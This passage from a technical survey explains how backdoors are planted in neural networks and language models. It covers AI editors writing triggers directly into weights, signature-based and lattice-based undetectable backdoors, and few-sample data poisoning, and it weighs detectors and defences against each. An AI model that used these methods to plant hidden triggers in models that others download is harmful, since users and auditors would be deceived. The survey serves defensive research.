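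This happened in the experiments too, on a smaller scale. When Liu and colleagues tested the edited Llama models on ordinary reviews from the other site, the error rate rose by 0.73 percentage points for positive reviews and fell by 0.55 for negative ones. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.09 points, although an average of 46.5 predictions changed in each test of about 4,100 reviews.

For each model, Liu and colleagues took the largest increase in errors across the four near misses and both classes. This worst-case increase averaged 3.7 points on the site used for editing and 6.5 on the other site. Edits made on IMDb transferred well to Yelp, with averages between 0.7 and 4.7 points for the three models. Edits made on Yelp transferred less well to IMDb, with averages between 8.8 and 10.5 points. They attribute the difference to Yelp's shorter, more uniform reviews, which give the editor less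 varied examples for learning what to ignore.

### How reliable are the editors?

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) judge the method much less favourably in *WeightBench*. They gave five language models up to 42 tasks and scored each attempt from 0 to 1, deducting points for damage to other abilities, large edits and heavy computation. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.829 at writing networks from scratch but only 0.404 at repairing existing ones. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.571 on the nine of 13 repair tasks it attempted. When the target was a language model, no editing model came close to a repair fitted with gradients, and Marasini and colleagues conclude that agents cannot yet patch language models.

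Their scores are lower bounds because runs that an automatic audit flagged for possible rule violations count as zero until someone reviews them, and nobody had reviewed them when the paper appeared. For half of the tasks, the reference solution used access that the editors did not have. Marasini and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, the only editor that succeeded on all of Wang and colleagues' targets.

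Skianis and Likas (2026) report a more favourable result in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. They gave each editing model 16 examples of a simple task, such as turning a word into its opposite, and let it run the target model up to 50 times. One editor, Astra, finished all 18 of its runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the edited models answered 92.6% of new items correctly. Fine-tuning on the same 16 examples reached between 86.5% and 88.2%. Part of the advantage came from the editors' prior knowledge of the tasks. When Astra could use only the 16 examples, the accuracy of its edited models fell to 81.0%.

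The edits in that study resemble backdoors, although nobody had asked for one. In 109 of 138 runs, the editor made its change conditional on the format of the prompt. Some edits used neurons that activated on this format but not on ordinary text. As a result, the edits often failed when the wording changed. When prompts were phrased as questions and answers, the accuracy of models edited by Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 88.5% to 13%. The backdoors could fail in the same way, because Wang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both used a fixed prompt template. An attacker who publishes a model usually can't control how other people phrase their prompts.

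Results also vary between attempts. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), Astra tried three times to improve the same small model's mathematics. The gains were 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 points, and the largest came from the smallest edit, which changed 1,023 parameters. In six of the paper's 16 editing sessions, Astra kept the original weights because it could not confirm that its changes helped.

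### Why a one-word trigger may be an easy case

A repair to a language model has to improve many different answers, each in its own way, whereas the classifier backdoors in these studies only have to recognise one string or patch and then favour one label. Liu and colleagues' task has just two labels, so a push in a single direction is enough, and the output is complete after one token. The trigger's position also helps. Wang and colleagues always put the word at the end of the article, just before the part of the prompt that asks for the topic. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in its notes that its edit used this position, but nobody tested the trigger anywhere else.

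von Csefalvay, Doma and colleagues (2026), in *IWIBench*, provide some evidence that the type of task matters. They asked ten configurations of language models to edit Gemma 3 4B, a model with about four billion parameters, in ten different ways. One task was to replace the usual class labels with arbitrary words, for instance "marble" instead of "negative". GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded on all 112 test items at each of three reasoning settings, and Astra succeeded on 99. No editor managed to make the model answer in a structured data format by default, and only one improved its control over the length of its answers, from two correct items in nine to three.

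Changing a label affects every input and needs no trigger, so it differs from planting a backdoor. The structured format was also unusually demanding, because the model had to extract the right information and arrange it correctly. Still, the pattern suggests that an editor can redirect a single choice more easily than it can control a whole answer.

The editor's tools probably matter too. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash planted all 18 of Liu and colleagues' backdoors but scored zero on von Csefalvay and colleagues' relabelling task. Liu and colleagues gave it tools for linear algebra and for recording the target's activations, but in the relabelling task it could not run code.

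### Larger models, longer outputs and further training

The largest model Wang and colleagues targeted had half a billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues' largest had three billion. Dabholkar and colleagues report successful backdoors in image-and-text models of up to 4.3 billion parameters, some of which produced a fixed piece of text. All of these models are small compared with leading language models. Skianis and Likas edited models of up to 14 billion parameters for harmless tasks, but some of the edits became very large, and one made the model useless for ordinary text. Hu and colleagues found much smaller gains on a model with nine billion parameters than on one with 0.8 billion. However, the larger model already solved 97.7% of the mathematics problems, so it had little room to improve, and a backdoor doesn't depend on room to improve.

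Nobody has yet shown that an editor can plant a trigger for open-ended behaviour, such as arguing for a false claim in the model's own words or pursuing a goal over many steps. Both main studies measured success on tasks where the model chooses between a few fixed labels.

Neither study tested whether these backdoors would survive if a user trained the model further. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) gives one reason to doubt that they would. Language models wrote networks with 57,000 parameters that played newly invented games, and the first update of ordinary training removed most of their success. Random noise of the same size as the update had a similar effect. The result may not apply to backdoor edits, which change a small part of a trained model, because those networks consisted entirely of written weights. The tests on fact edits showed that further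 training can erase an edit in one model and leave it almost intact in another.

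## Finding and removing a backdoor written into the weights

Further training sometimes erases a backdoor from a model's weights, but a defender can't rely on it. Most other defences come from research on backdoors learned from poisoned data. They look for side effects of that learning, which a direct edit may not produce.

### Four older defences

A trigger works as a shortcut. A small patch is enough to move any image into the attacker's class, while moving images into an ordinary class takes larger changes. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, use this difference to detect backdoors. For each class $t$, the defender searches for the smallest patch that sends almost all clean images to that class. The patch has a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, whose entries between 0 and 1 determine how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. Gradient descent minimises

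$$\sum_x \ell\big(t,\ f((1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta)\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1,$$

where $\ell$ is the classification error and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for large masks.

The defender then looks for a class with an unusually small patch. A patch's anomaly index is the difference between its size and the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such differences. Suppose the ten patches for a digit classifier cover 12, 60, 65, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100 pixels. The median size is 77.5 and the median difference is 12.5, so the smallest patch has an index of 65.5 / (1.4826 × 12.5), or about 3.5. The defender treats a class as backdoored if its patch is unusually small and has an index above 2. In the original tests, all six backdoored models scored above 3 and their clean counterparts below 2. But on a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the method also flagged 23 classes that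 had no backdoor.

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, that it works on any image and that most classes have no backdoor. It also needs more than two classes. With only two, both patch sizes are equally far from the median, so the anomaly index is always 0.67, which is too low to raise a flag. The method would therefore never flag a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative.

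*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tests each input while the model is in use. The defender blends the input with many clean images, one at a time. An image of an 8 usually gets different labels when blended with a 5, a 3 or a 0, but if the image contains the trigger, the model keeps giving the attacker's label. The defender measures how spread out each prediction is by its entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of class $i$. A prediction split evenly between four classes has an entropy of 2, and one that gives 98% to a single class and 2% to another has an entropy of 0.14. The defender rejects inputs whose entropy is too low across the blends. The paper reports no missed triggers and no wrongly rejected clean inputs on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. STRIP needs only the model's outputs and some clean images, but it assumes that the trigger overrides everything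 else in the image and still works after blending.

*RAP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar idea to text. The defender picks a rare word and adjusts only its embedding, until adding the word to clean text lowers the probability of a chosen class by a moderate amount, such as 0.1. The same word should barely affect text that contains a trigger for that class, because the trigger dominates the prediction. In one test, a trigger still worked in 99.56% of cases when random words surrounded it. The defender rejects any text for which the probability of the chosen class falls by less than a threshold. This takes only two predictions per input, but the defender has to guess which class the attacker is targeting.

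Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, try to remove a backdoor by pruning the neurons it uses, which they assume are inactive on clean inputs. The defender records each neuron's average activation on clean data, prunes the least active neurons first, and stops when clean accuracy has fallen by a set amount. The first neurons pruned usually do nothing, the next serve the backdoor, and the last serve the model's ordinary task. With a 4% limit on the loss of clean accuracy, pruning reduced the backdoor's success rate from 99% to 0% in face recognition, from 77% to 13% in speech recognition, and from 98% to 35% in traffic-sign detection.

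An attacker who expects pruning can train the same neurons to handle both clean and triggered inputs, so the full defence, fine-pruning, also fine-tunes the pruned model on clean data. But Wang, Yao and colleagues found that fine-pruning quickly lowered the performance of their traffic-sign model.

### HPMI's results against the four defences

Zhao and colleagues tested all four defences on HPMI, their attack that replaces one attention head throughout a transformer. The table shows the results for the noise patch on images and for rare words in text.

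| Model and data | Neural Cleanse index | Triggered inputs that passed STRIP | Triggered inputs that passed RAP | Clean accuracy after last pruning step | Attack success rate after last pruning step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 95.55% | – | 12.28% | 100% |
| ViT-L, CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 99.60% | – | 17.74% | 100% |
| DeiT-B, CIFAR-10 | 1.59 | 98.50% | – | 16.34% | 99.22% |
| ViT-B, GTSRB | 0.22 | 98.7% | – | 0.073% | 100% |
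| ViT-L, GTSRB | 0.62 | 99.7% | – | 16.23% | 98.75% |
| DeiT-B, GTSRB | 1.03 | 99.5% | – | 14.6% | 99.46% |
| BERT-B, SST-2 | – | 26.97% | 69.19% | 49.19% | 77.3% |
| BERT-M, SST-2 | – | 49.45% | 73.35% | 53.78% | 85.86% |
| BERT-B, AG News | – | 33.99% | 72.70% | 49.19% | 77.30% |
| BERT-M, AG News | – | 99.15% | 68.72% | 69.88% | 99.94% |

Neural Cleanse found none of the image backdoors, and STRIP did little better on images with the noise patch. Zhao and colleagues set STRIP's threshold to reject 1% of clean inputs, so a random detector would have let through 99% of triggered ones. When the trigger was a faint cartoon blended over the whole image, STRIP let through between 78.25% and 98.45% of triggered images.

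One reason may be that Zhao and colleagues add only as much to the target's logit as the attack needs. If the head adds 10, for example, the model predicts the target for blended images where the target's logit was 6 below the highest, but not for those where it was 12 below. The labels therefore vary in much the same way as they do for a clean image.

The results on text don't fully support the claim that HPMI bypasses all four defences. On BERT-B, STRIP caught 73% of triggered film reviews and 66% of triggered news items. RAP caught 27% to 31% of triggered texts. Zhao and colleagues drew their triggers from a list that included the word they inserted for RAP, which would have distorted the RAP test if they also used that word as a trigger.

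The fine-pruning figures don't show whether the defence works. Zhao and colleagues pruned 50 neurons at a time and reported only the last step, when clean accuracy had collapsed. On CIFAR-10, the pruned models scored between 11% and 18%, where random guessing would score 10%. On film reviews, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. A defender would have stopped pruning after losing a few points of accuracy and then fine-tuned the model, so the high success rates at the last step don't show how well moderate pruning works. The two BERT-B rows also have identical pruning results on different datasets, which suggests a copying error.

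Fine-pruning might still work poorly against HPMI. Layer normalisation within the inserted strip keeps its internal values at a steady size, even on clean inputs. Only the strip's final output has to be close to 0, so the neurons inside it may be as active as any others and not among the first pruned. The neurons that Zeng and colleagues edit in their Lazarus attack are easier targets for pruning because they stay almost inactive on ordinary text. Zeng and colleagues note that this does not prove a particular pruning rule would remove them.

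### Would fine-tuning remove the inserted head?

Zhao and colleagues claim that fine-tuning cannot remove their backdoor because the gradient for the inserted head's weights is zero. They argue that the rest of the network does not affect the head. But the gradient depends on whether the head affects the loss, which it does through the target class's logit.

Let $s(x)$ be the head's output, $q$ the probability that the model assigns to the target class $\hat y$, and $w$ any weight in the head. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the chain rule gives

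$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = \big(q - \mathbf{1}[y = \hat y]\big)\,\frac{\partial s(x)}{\partial w},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y = \hat y]$ is 1 for inputs that belong to the target class and 0 for all others. The first factor is never exactly zero because $q$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The gradient therefore vanishes only if the second factor is zero, meaning that a small change to $w$ leaves the head's output unchanged. An output near 0 is not enough. The function $s = w - 3$ equals 0 at $w = 3$, but its slope there is 1.

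The nine-pixel detector described earlier meets this condition. If the nine pixels of a clean image add up to 4, the neuron receives $4 - 8.5 = -4.5$ and its ReLU outputs 0, even after a small change to any weight. HPMI has no such cut-off at its output. In Zhao and colleagues' equations, the last layer normalisation adds a learned shift to each entry of the stream, and the output layer adds up the strip's entries with a weight of 1. The derivative of $s$ with respect to each of the strip's shifts is therefore 1 on every input. If the model gives a cat picture a 2% probability of being an automobile, the gradient for each of those shifts is 0.02.

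This disproves the zero-gradient argument, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning would remove the backdoor. Clean images of the target class push the shift one way and all other images push it the other way, so the effects partly cancel. Nothing in the clean data directly penalises the response to the trigger. But fine-tuning can change the zero weights that separate the strip from the rest of the model, and the proof of the attack depends on that separation. Zhao and colleagues report no fine-tuning test. Fine-tuning did weaken the handcrafted backdoors described earlier, even though their designers aimed for zero gradients on most clean images.

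### Zeros in the weight matrices

A defender who looks at the weights could easily find HPMI. The construction sets to zero every weight that links the strip to the rest of the model, and trained weights are almost never exactly zero. In a 768 × 768 matrix, a defender who counted zeros row by row would find 64 rows with 704 zeros each, and the same pattern in every layer.

The output layer would also reveal the attacker's target, because the strip connects to no other class. An attacker could replace the zeros with small random numbers, but the strip and the other heads would then affect each other slightly, and the weights would still be unusually small. Pruning also leaves zeros, so an active block surrounded by zeros doesn't prove tampering, but it would be a good reason to look closer.

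### A detector for edited neurons

Lazarus has no large blocks of zeros, since it changes only a handful of neurons. Zeng and colleagues looked for other traces. A neuron that forces a particular token has to make a large contribution to the residual stream, which puts a lower limit on its weights. With $w^g$, $w^u$ and $w^d$ as its gate, up and down vectors, the size of its activation on an input $h$ is at most $\|w^g\|\,\|w^u\|\,\|h\|^2$. If the neuron must add a vector of length $c$ to the stream, then

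$$\|w^g\|\,\|w^u\|\,\|w^d\| \ge \frac{c}{\|h\|^2}.$$

Zeng and colleagues prove a version of this bound for whole payloads. It applies to every edited neuron if each token has exactly one such neuron and the neurons' contributions are strong and independent enough. An attacker who spreads the payload over more neurons weakens the guarantee.

The detector combines five measurements from the last feed-forward layer and does not need the original model for comparison. Three concern the neuron with the longest down vector: the length of that vector, how closely it points towards a single token, and how closely the neuron's gate and up vectors align. The other two are based on scanning every neuron for an unusual combination of gate, up and down vector lengths, and came from studying how language models recognise edited checkpoints.

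Zeng and colleagues trained the detector on 151 checkpoints and tested it on 66 others. The detector flagged 32 of the 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%). The best single measurement, the direction of the down vector, had the same false-positive rate but found only 77.1% of the edits.

The test was easier than screening unknown models. All the edited checkpoints were Lazarus variants of the same three base models, and many differed only in their training settings, so the detector had seen close relatives of almost everything it had to find. With only 31 clean checkpoints, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. We can't tell from these results how well the detector would find HPMI, BadEdit or the edits written by language models.

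Language models can also inspect the weights directly. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 one checkpoint at a time, with up to two hours for each and no reference model. Astra correctly identified 83 of 114 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged one of 103 clean ones, but it reached no decision on the other 102 clean ones. Opus 5.5 judged 96 of the clean checkpoints to be clean, but also 47 of the edited ones.

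### What a flag means when tampering is rare

Suppose attackers have tampered with one in every 1,000 checkpoints on a public hub. Among 100,000 checkpoints, 100 are edited and 99,900 are clean. At the rates measured in the test, the detector flags 91 of the edited checkpoints and about 9,670 of the clean ones. The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{91}{91 + 9{,}670} \approx 0.9\%.$$

More than 99 of every 100 flags would be false alarms. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, or one false alarm in 1,100 clean checkpoints. Measuring a rate that low would take thousands of clean checkpoints.

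The detector could still be useful for a first screening, after which a hub could examine the flagged checkpoints more closely. If the attacker used this kind of edit, a checkpoint that passes has about a 1 in 10,500 chance of being edited, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the test. At Astra's measured rates, about 7% of flagged checkpoints would actually be edited, although that figure depends on a single false alarm.

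Ordinary performance tests are not a good second check. Liu and colleagues used their DeepSeek editor to plant backdoors in review classifiers and found that general benchmarks, fluency measures and overall accuracy all failed to reveal the edits. They also argue that Neural Cleanse, STRIP and fine-pruning rely on assumptions from image classification that transfer poorly to language models.

### Comparing a model with its original

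If a defender has the original model and a checkpoint is supposed to be an exact copy of it, comparing cryptographic hashes of the two files will reveal a change to even one weight. This check would expose HPMI, Lazarus and Astra's six-parameter edit of the digit network equally well.

The comparison is harder when the checkpoint has been legitimately fine-tuned or compressed, because these processes usually change weights throughout the model. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing such models with the base model that the publisher names, since their attack changes only a few vectors, but by a lot. They report no measurements of how well this comparison works. Other edits may be harder to tell from legitimate changes. BadEdit makes a low-rank change to a few matrices, but so does LoRA, a common, legitimate fine-tuning method. An attacker could also fine-tune or compress the model after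 planting the backdoor, which would add many harmless changes to the comparison.

Provenance records help establish which original to use. Zeng and colleagues recommend signed manifests that document where a model came from, how it relates to earlier versions and how it was fine-tuned. A recipient can check who signed the manifest and whether anyone has changed the model since. AIBOM and C2PA are two existing standards for such records. C2PA began as a way to authenticate photographs and other media.

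A signature doesn't show that a model is safe. An employee could edit the weights before the company signs them, or the weights could already contain a backdoor from poisoned training data. A check at download also misses later changes, including bit flips in memory. For these reasons, Zeng and colleagues also recommend restricting what an agent can access, logging its commands and requiring approval for important actions. These measures can limit the damage even if every test misses the backdoor.

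### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The attacks described so far leave traces in the weights, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors leave none that an efficient test could find. In their definition, the attacker holds a secret key and can use it to change any input slightly so that the model gives a different answer. The change can differ between inputs, so there may be no fixed trigger for Neural Cleanse to search for.

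Their first construction works with any classifier and uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a component that reads one part of the input as a message and another as its signature. In a loan application, for instance, the signature could be in the last digits of the requested amount. If the signature is valid, the component changes the decision. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered models disagree. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which is true if there are one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). It covers only defenders who are limited to querying the model. Someone who reads the weights might recognise the component that checks signatures. The backdoor also survives further training by gradient descent.

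The second construction holds up even if the defender sees all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that computes many values of the form

$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)$$

with random vectors $g_i$ and trains only the layer after them. The attacker chooses a secret vector $v$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i, v\rangle$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $v$ to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign and flips the classifier's answer. The attacker runs the rest of the training honestly.

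Distinguishing these vectors from ordinary random ones would require solving the continuous learning-with-errors problem, which is hard if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. A similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons relies on sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) being hard. Sparse PCA is hard if nobody can efficiently find a planted clique, a group of nodes, all connected to each other, hidden in a random graph.

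All these assumptions concern polynomial time, meaning running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, would refute them all. A subexponential algorithm would not by itself refute them, because subexponential time can still grow faster than any polynomial. For planted clique, simple search already runs in subexponential time. The proofs don't address whether a faster algorithm would weaken cryptographic keys of a particular size.

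### From simple networks to language models

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that, when defenders can read the weights, the proof covers only networks with a single layer of weights from a known random distribution. A trained transformer has many layers, and nobody has an exact formula for the distribution of its weights.

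*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to language models, but only if honest developers obfuscate their models too. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), the method turns the network into a circuit of logic gates, embeds the backdoor and converts the result back into a network. The proof requires one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell apart two with the same behaviour. This kind of obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary transformers with readable weights.

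*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows how to plant a backdoor in deep networks without obfuscation. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ inputs into $m$ values, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The trainer chooses a secret vector $z$, then generates the matrix so that $x$ and $x + z$ always produce unusually similar outputs. The distribution of backdoored models differs from that of clean ones by only about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so even unlimited computing power barely helps to tell them apart. Finding a comparable pair of inputs without $z$ would require solving hard lattice problems. The backdoor doesn't force a chosen label, and ordinary transformers don't meet these conditions on the layers.

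Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in the Fourier construction, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. People without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the classifier at least as well as the attacker's do, so the key gives the attacker no real advantage.

These results rule out a detector that works on every model, but they don't show that the attacks described earlier are undetectable. No comparable proof exists for HPMI or Lazarus, and both leave visible patterns. The theory shows that Kaneko's result on poisoned data can't extend to all weight edits, because an attacker who writes the weights can build in a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

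### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input and combining the model's answers. This can work if the defender knows how large the attacker's changes to the input may be. However, an attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can prepare for it. Noise strong enough to mask a large trigger may also ruin the model's answers to clean inputs.

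If the trainer can cheat only by choosing the random numbers, the customer can supply them and demand a proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. Such proofs require much more work than the training itself. They also don't help someone who downloads a finished model or relies on the trainer's expertise to design the procedure.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) gives a provable defense for tasks with a simple mathematical structure. If the correct answers follow a linear function $f$, then $f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r)$ for any $r$. The defender picks a random $r$, runs the model on $x + r$ and $r$ instead of $x$, and subtracts the second output from the first. If the inputs come from a suitable finite set, $x + r$ and $r$ are each completely random on their own, so a trigger in $x$ doesn't make either output more likely to be wrong. If the model is wrong on 1% of all inputs,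 the result is therefore wrong at most 2% of the time, even if the attacker chose $x$. Taking the majority of three runs lowers this to about 0.1%.

The method also works for functions close to polynomials and for some functions that are mostly the sum of a few strong waves. It treats the model as a black box, so it works however the attacker planted the backdoor. But recognising traffic signs or choosing an agent's next command has no known structure of this kind. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* leaves open whether similar methods exist for functions that are common in real data, and whether access to the weights would help.

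## How many poisoned samples earlier theory required

Before 2025, researchers had proved that one poisoned sample is enough for an omniscient attacker, who knows all the clean training data. For attackers who know less, the proofs required many more samples.

### Cancelling the clean gradient

The one-sample result comes from distributed training, where many computers each propose a change to the model and a server combines the proposals. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one dishonest computer can dictate the outcome if the server takes an average or any other weighted sum. For example, if two honest computers propose 2 and 4 and the attacker wants the average to be 10, the attacker proposes 24, because (2 + 4 + 24)/3 = 10. This works for vectors too, but the attacker has to know the other proposals.

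Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, applied the idea to training samples. A linear regression model with parameters $\alpha$ predicts the number $\alpha^\top x$ for an input $x$. If the label is $y$, the loss and its gradient are

$$\ell = \tfrac12(\alpha^\top x - y)^2, \qquad \nabla \ell = (\alpha^\top x - y)\,x.$$

The gradient is the residual (the prediction minus the label) times the input. Let $\alpha$ be the parameters the attacker wants, and let $G$ be the sum of the clean samples' gradients at $\alpha$. The attacker needs a sample whose gradient is $-G$. To find one, the attacker picks any residual $c \neq 0$ and sets

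$$x_p = -\frac{G}{c}, \qquad y_p = \alpha^\top x_p - c.$$

The residual on this sample is $c$, so its gradient is $c\,x_p = -G$, and the gradients of all the samples add up to zero.

Suppose the clean data consist of the input $(1,0)$ with label −2 and the input $(0,1)$ with label 5. The parameters $(-2,5)$ fit both exactly, but the attacker wants the parameters $(1,1)$. At $(1,1)$ the residuals are 3 and −4, so the clean gradient is $G = (3,-4)$. With $c = 5$, the poisoned input is $(-0.6, 0.8)$. The model's prediction for it is 0.2, so its label must be 0.2 − 5 = −4.8. The poisoned sample's gradient is then $5 \cdot (-0.6, 0.8) = (-3, 4)$, which cancels $G$.

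A zero gradient doesn't always mean that the parameters are the best ones. It does here because squared error is convex, which means that the total loss $L$ never falls below any of its tangents. For any other parameters $\beta$,

$$L(\beta) \ge L(\alpha) + \nabla L(\alpha)^\top(\beta - \alpha) = L(\alpha).$$

Therefore, no other parameters can fit the poisoned dataset better. In the example, the total loss is 25 at $(1,1)$ and 50 at the old optimum, $(-2,5)$. A neural network's loss is not convex, so a point with zero gradient may be a poor fit that training never reaches.

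The attacker can choose any parameters, including ones that predict well on ordinary inputs and give a large weight to a trigger. But the poisoned sample may have to be extreme. $G$ is a sum over all clean samples, so with 1,000 copies of each of the two clean samples in the example, the poisoned sample would need a gradient 1,000 times as large. Hoang points out that limiting the size of inputs prevents such arbitrary control. Linear regression also needs a limit on labels, because otherwise the attacker can use a smaller input by choosing a larger residual. With $c = 1$, the poisoned input in the example would be $(-3,4)$, which is five times as long as with $c = 5$.

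Hoang states the same result for logistic regression, which predicts the probability of one of two labels, but there it doesn't hold for every choice of parameters. For any sample, the product of $\alpha$ and the sample's gradient is at least about −0.28, but cancelling the clean gradient can require a much lower value. Samples that a logistic model already fits well have little effect on it, so one sample can't make the model far more confident than the rest of the data justify.

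Some training methods limit the influence of each sample, for example by shortening large gradients before averaging them. For these methods, Hoang proves that $P$ poisoned samples among $H$ honest ones can turn any chosen parameter values into a point where training gets stuck if $P \ge 13H/\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the number of parameters. The proof assumes that honest inputs point in all directions equally often and that there are many more of them than parameters. With one poisoned sample per 100 honest ones, models with at least 1.69 million parameters satisfy the inequality.

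### Few-sample attacks on neural networks

Hayase and Oh (2022), in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, also assumed an attacker who knows the training data, but they attacked neural networks. They approximated the network with kernel regression, which predicts labels from the similarity between a new input and each training sample. They measured similarity with the neural tangent kernel, which describes how training on one input changes the network's output on another. Because kernel regression has an exact formula for the trained model, the attacker can calculate how a small change to a poisoned image would affect the backdoor, and use gradient descent to improve the image.

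The target network classified CIFAR-10 photographs as trucks or deer, and the trigger was a pattern of faint stripes. The table shows the attack success rate on test images. In ordinary poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to randomly chosen truck images and labels them as deer.

| Poisoned images | Optimised images, kernel model | Optimised images, neural network | Ordinary poisoning, neural network |
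|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.2% | 11.0% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 35.2% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 95.2% | 72.1% | 21.3% |
| 30 | 96.4% | 90.7% | 49.6% |

One poisoned image was enough to plant the backdoor in the kernel model but not in the network. Even without poisoning, the network gave the attacker's label to 5.5% of triggered images. With 300 ordinary poisoned images, that rate rose to 89.3%, and 30 optimised images did about as well.

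The optimised images contained a weaker version of the trigger than the test images did. A simplified example shows why this helps. Suppose the trigger changes one feature that is 0 in all clean data. The feature is 0.1 in the poisoned image, and the model's output on that image must rise by 2 to fit the false label. If only this feature raises the output, it needs a weight of 20. The feature is 1 in a test image with the full trigger, so the output there rises by 20. This advantage depends on the model fitting the poisoned image exactly. A penalty on large weights would reduce the advantage.

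The attack still worked, though less well, when the attacker knew only part of the data. In a separate test with ten poisoned images, the success rate fell from 96.3% when the attacker knew all the data to 73.4% when the attacker knew a quarter of it. The choice of learning method mattered much more. On the training data, one poisoned image achieved a 100% success rate with the neural tangent kernel, while ten achieved only 11% with the Laplace kernel, in which a training sample's influence fades quickly with distance.

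In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues needed only one poisoned image and no knowledge of the training data, but for the narrower goal of making the model misclassify one particular test image, such as a photograph of a fish. They altered a photograph of a dog very slightly, so that a person would still label it "dog" but a pretrained network's internal features for it nearly matched those for the fish. When the victim retrained the network's last layer with the altered photograph in the training data, the layer learned to classify that photograph as a dog and therefore classified the fish as a dog too.

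The attack succeeded for all 1,099 test images that Shafahi and colleagues tried, with a new poisoned image and a new training run for each. The retrained layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image exactly. They say such a perfect result is not possible in general. When the victim retrained all the layers of a different network, the features changed and moved the poisoned image away from its target. The attack then succeeded in at most 60% of cases, even with 50 poisoned images.

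The attacker has to know the target image in advance, and the attack uses no trigger and doesn't affect other images. A backdoor has to work on inputs the attacker has never seen, so the model must learn a general rule from one poisoned sample.

### Spare capacity

To learn such a rule, a model needs capacity beyond what its main task uses. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) turned this idea into an exact condition for classifiers with two labels. The paper assumes that some model in a given class, such as all linear classifiers, labels all clean data correctly. The memorization capacity is then the largest number of sets of inputs, all absent from the clean data, that models in the class can label in every possible combination while still labeling the clean data correctly.

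A backdoor attack that meets Manoj and Blum's criteria exists if and only if the class can memorize at least one set of triggered inputs in this way. If the class has a capacity of $k$, an attacker can plant $k$ backdoors with different triggers at once.

Linear classifiers have spare capacity when the data don't use all the available dimensions. If 100 of an image's 784 pixels are black in every clean image, the capacity is at least 100. The capacity is zero if clean data fill a solid convex region and inputs outside it are not allowed, because every change to the boundary then mislabels some clean inputs.

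The proof in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* includes a formula for a classifier with a backdoor. Suppose the original classifier gives clean inputs scores between −3 and 3, and the trigger raises an unused feature from 0 to at least 0.5. The new classifier keeps the old weights and gives the unused feature a weight of 2 × 3/0.5 = 12. Clean inputs keep their scores, but triggered inputs gain at least 6 points, which raises even a score of −3 to at least 3.

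The existence of this classifier doesn't mean that training will find it. Manoj and Blum assume only that the learner returns some classifier with as few training errors as possible. With a single poisoned sample, the learner might fit the false label through other features of that image and ignore the trigger. The attacker needs enough poisoned samples that any classifier that fits them all also responds to the trigger on new inputs. The number that Manoj and Blum prove sufficient is of the order of

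$$\frac{\text{VC} + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error on triggered inputs and $\delta$ is the allowed chance that the attack fails. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with $d$ input features it is $d + 1$.

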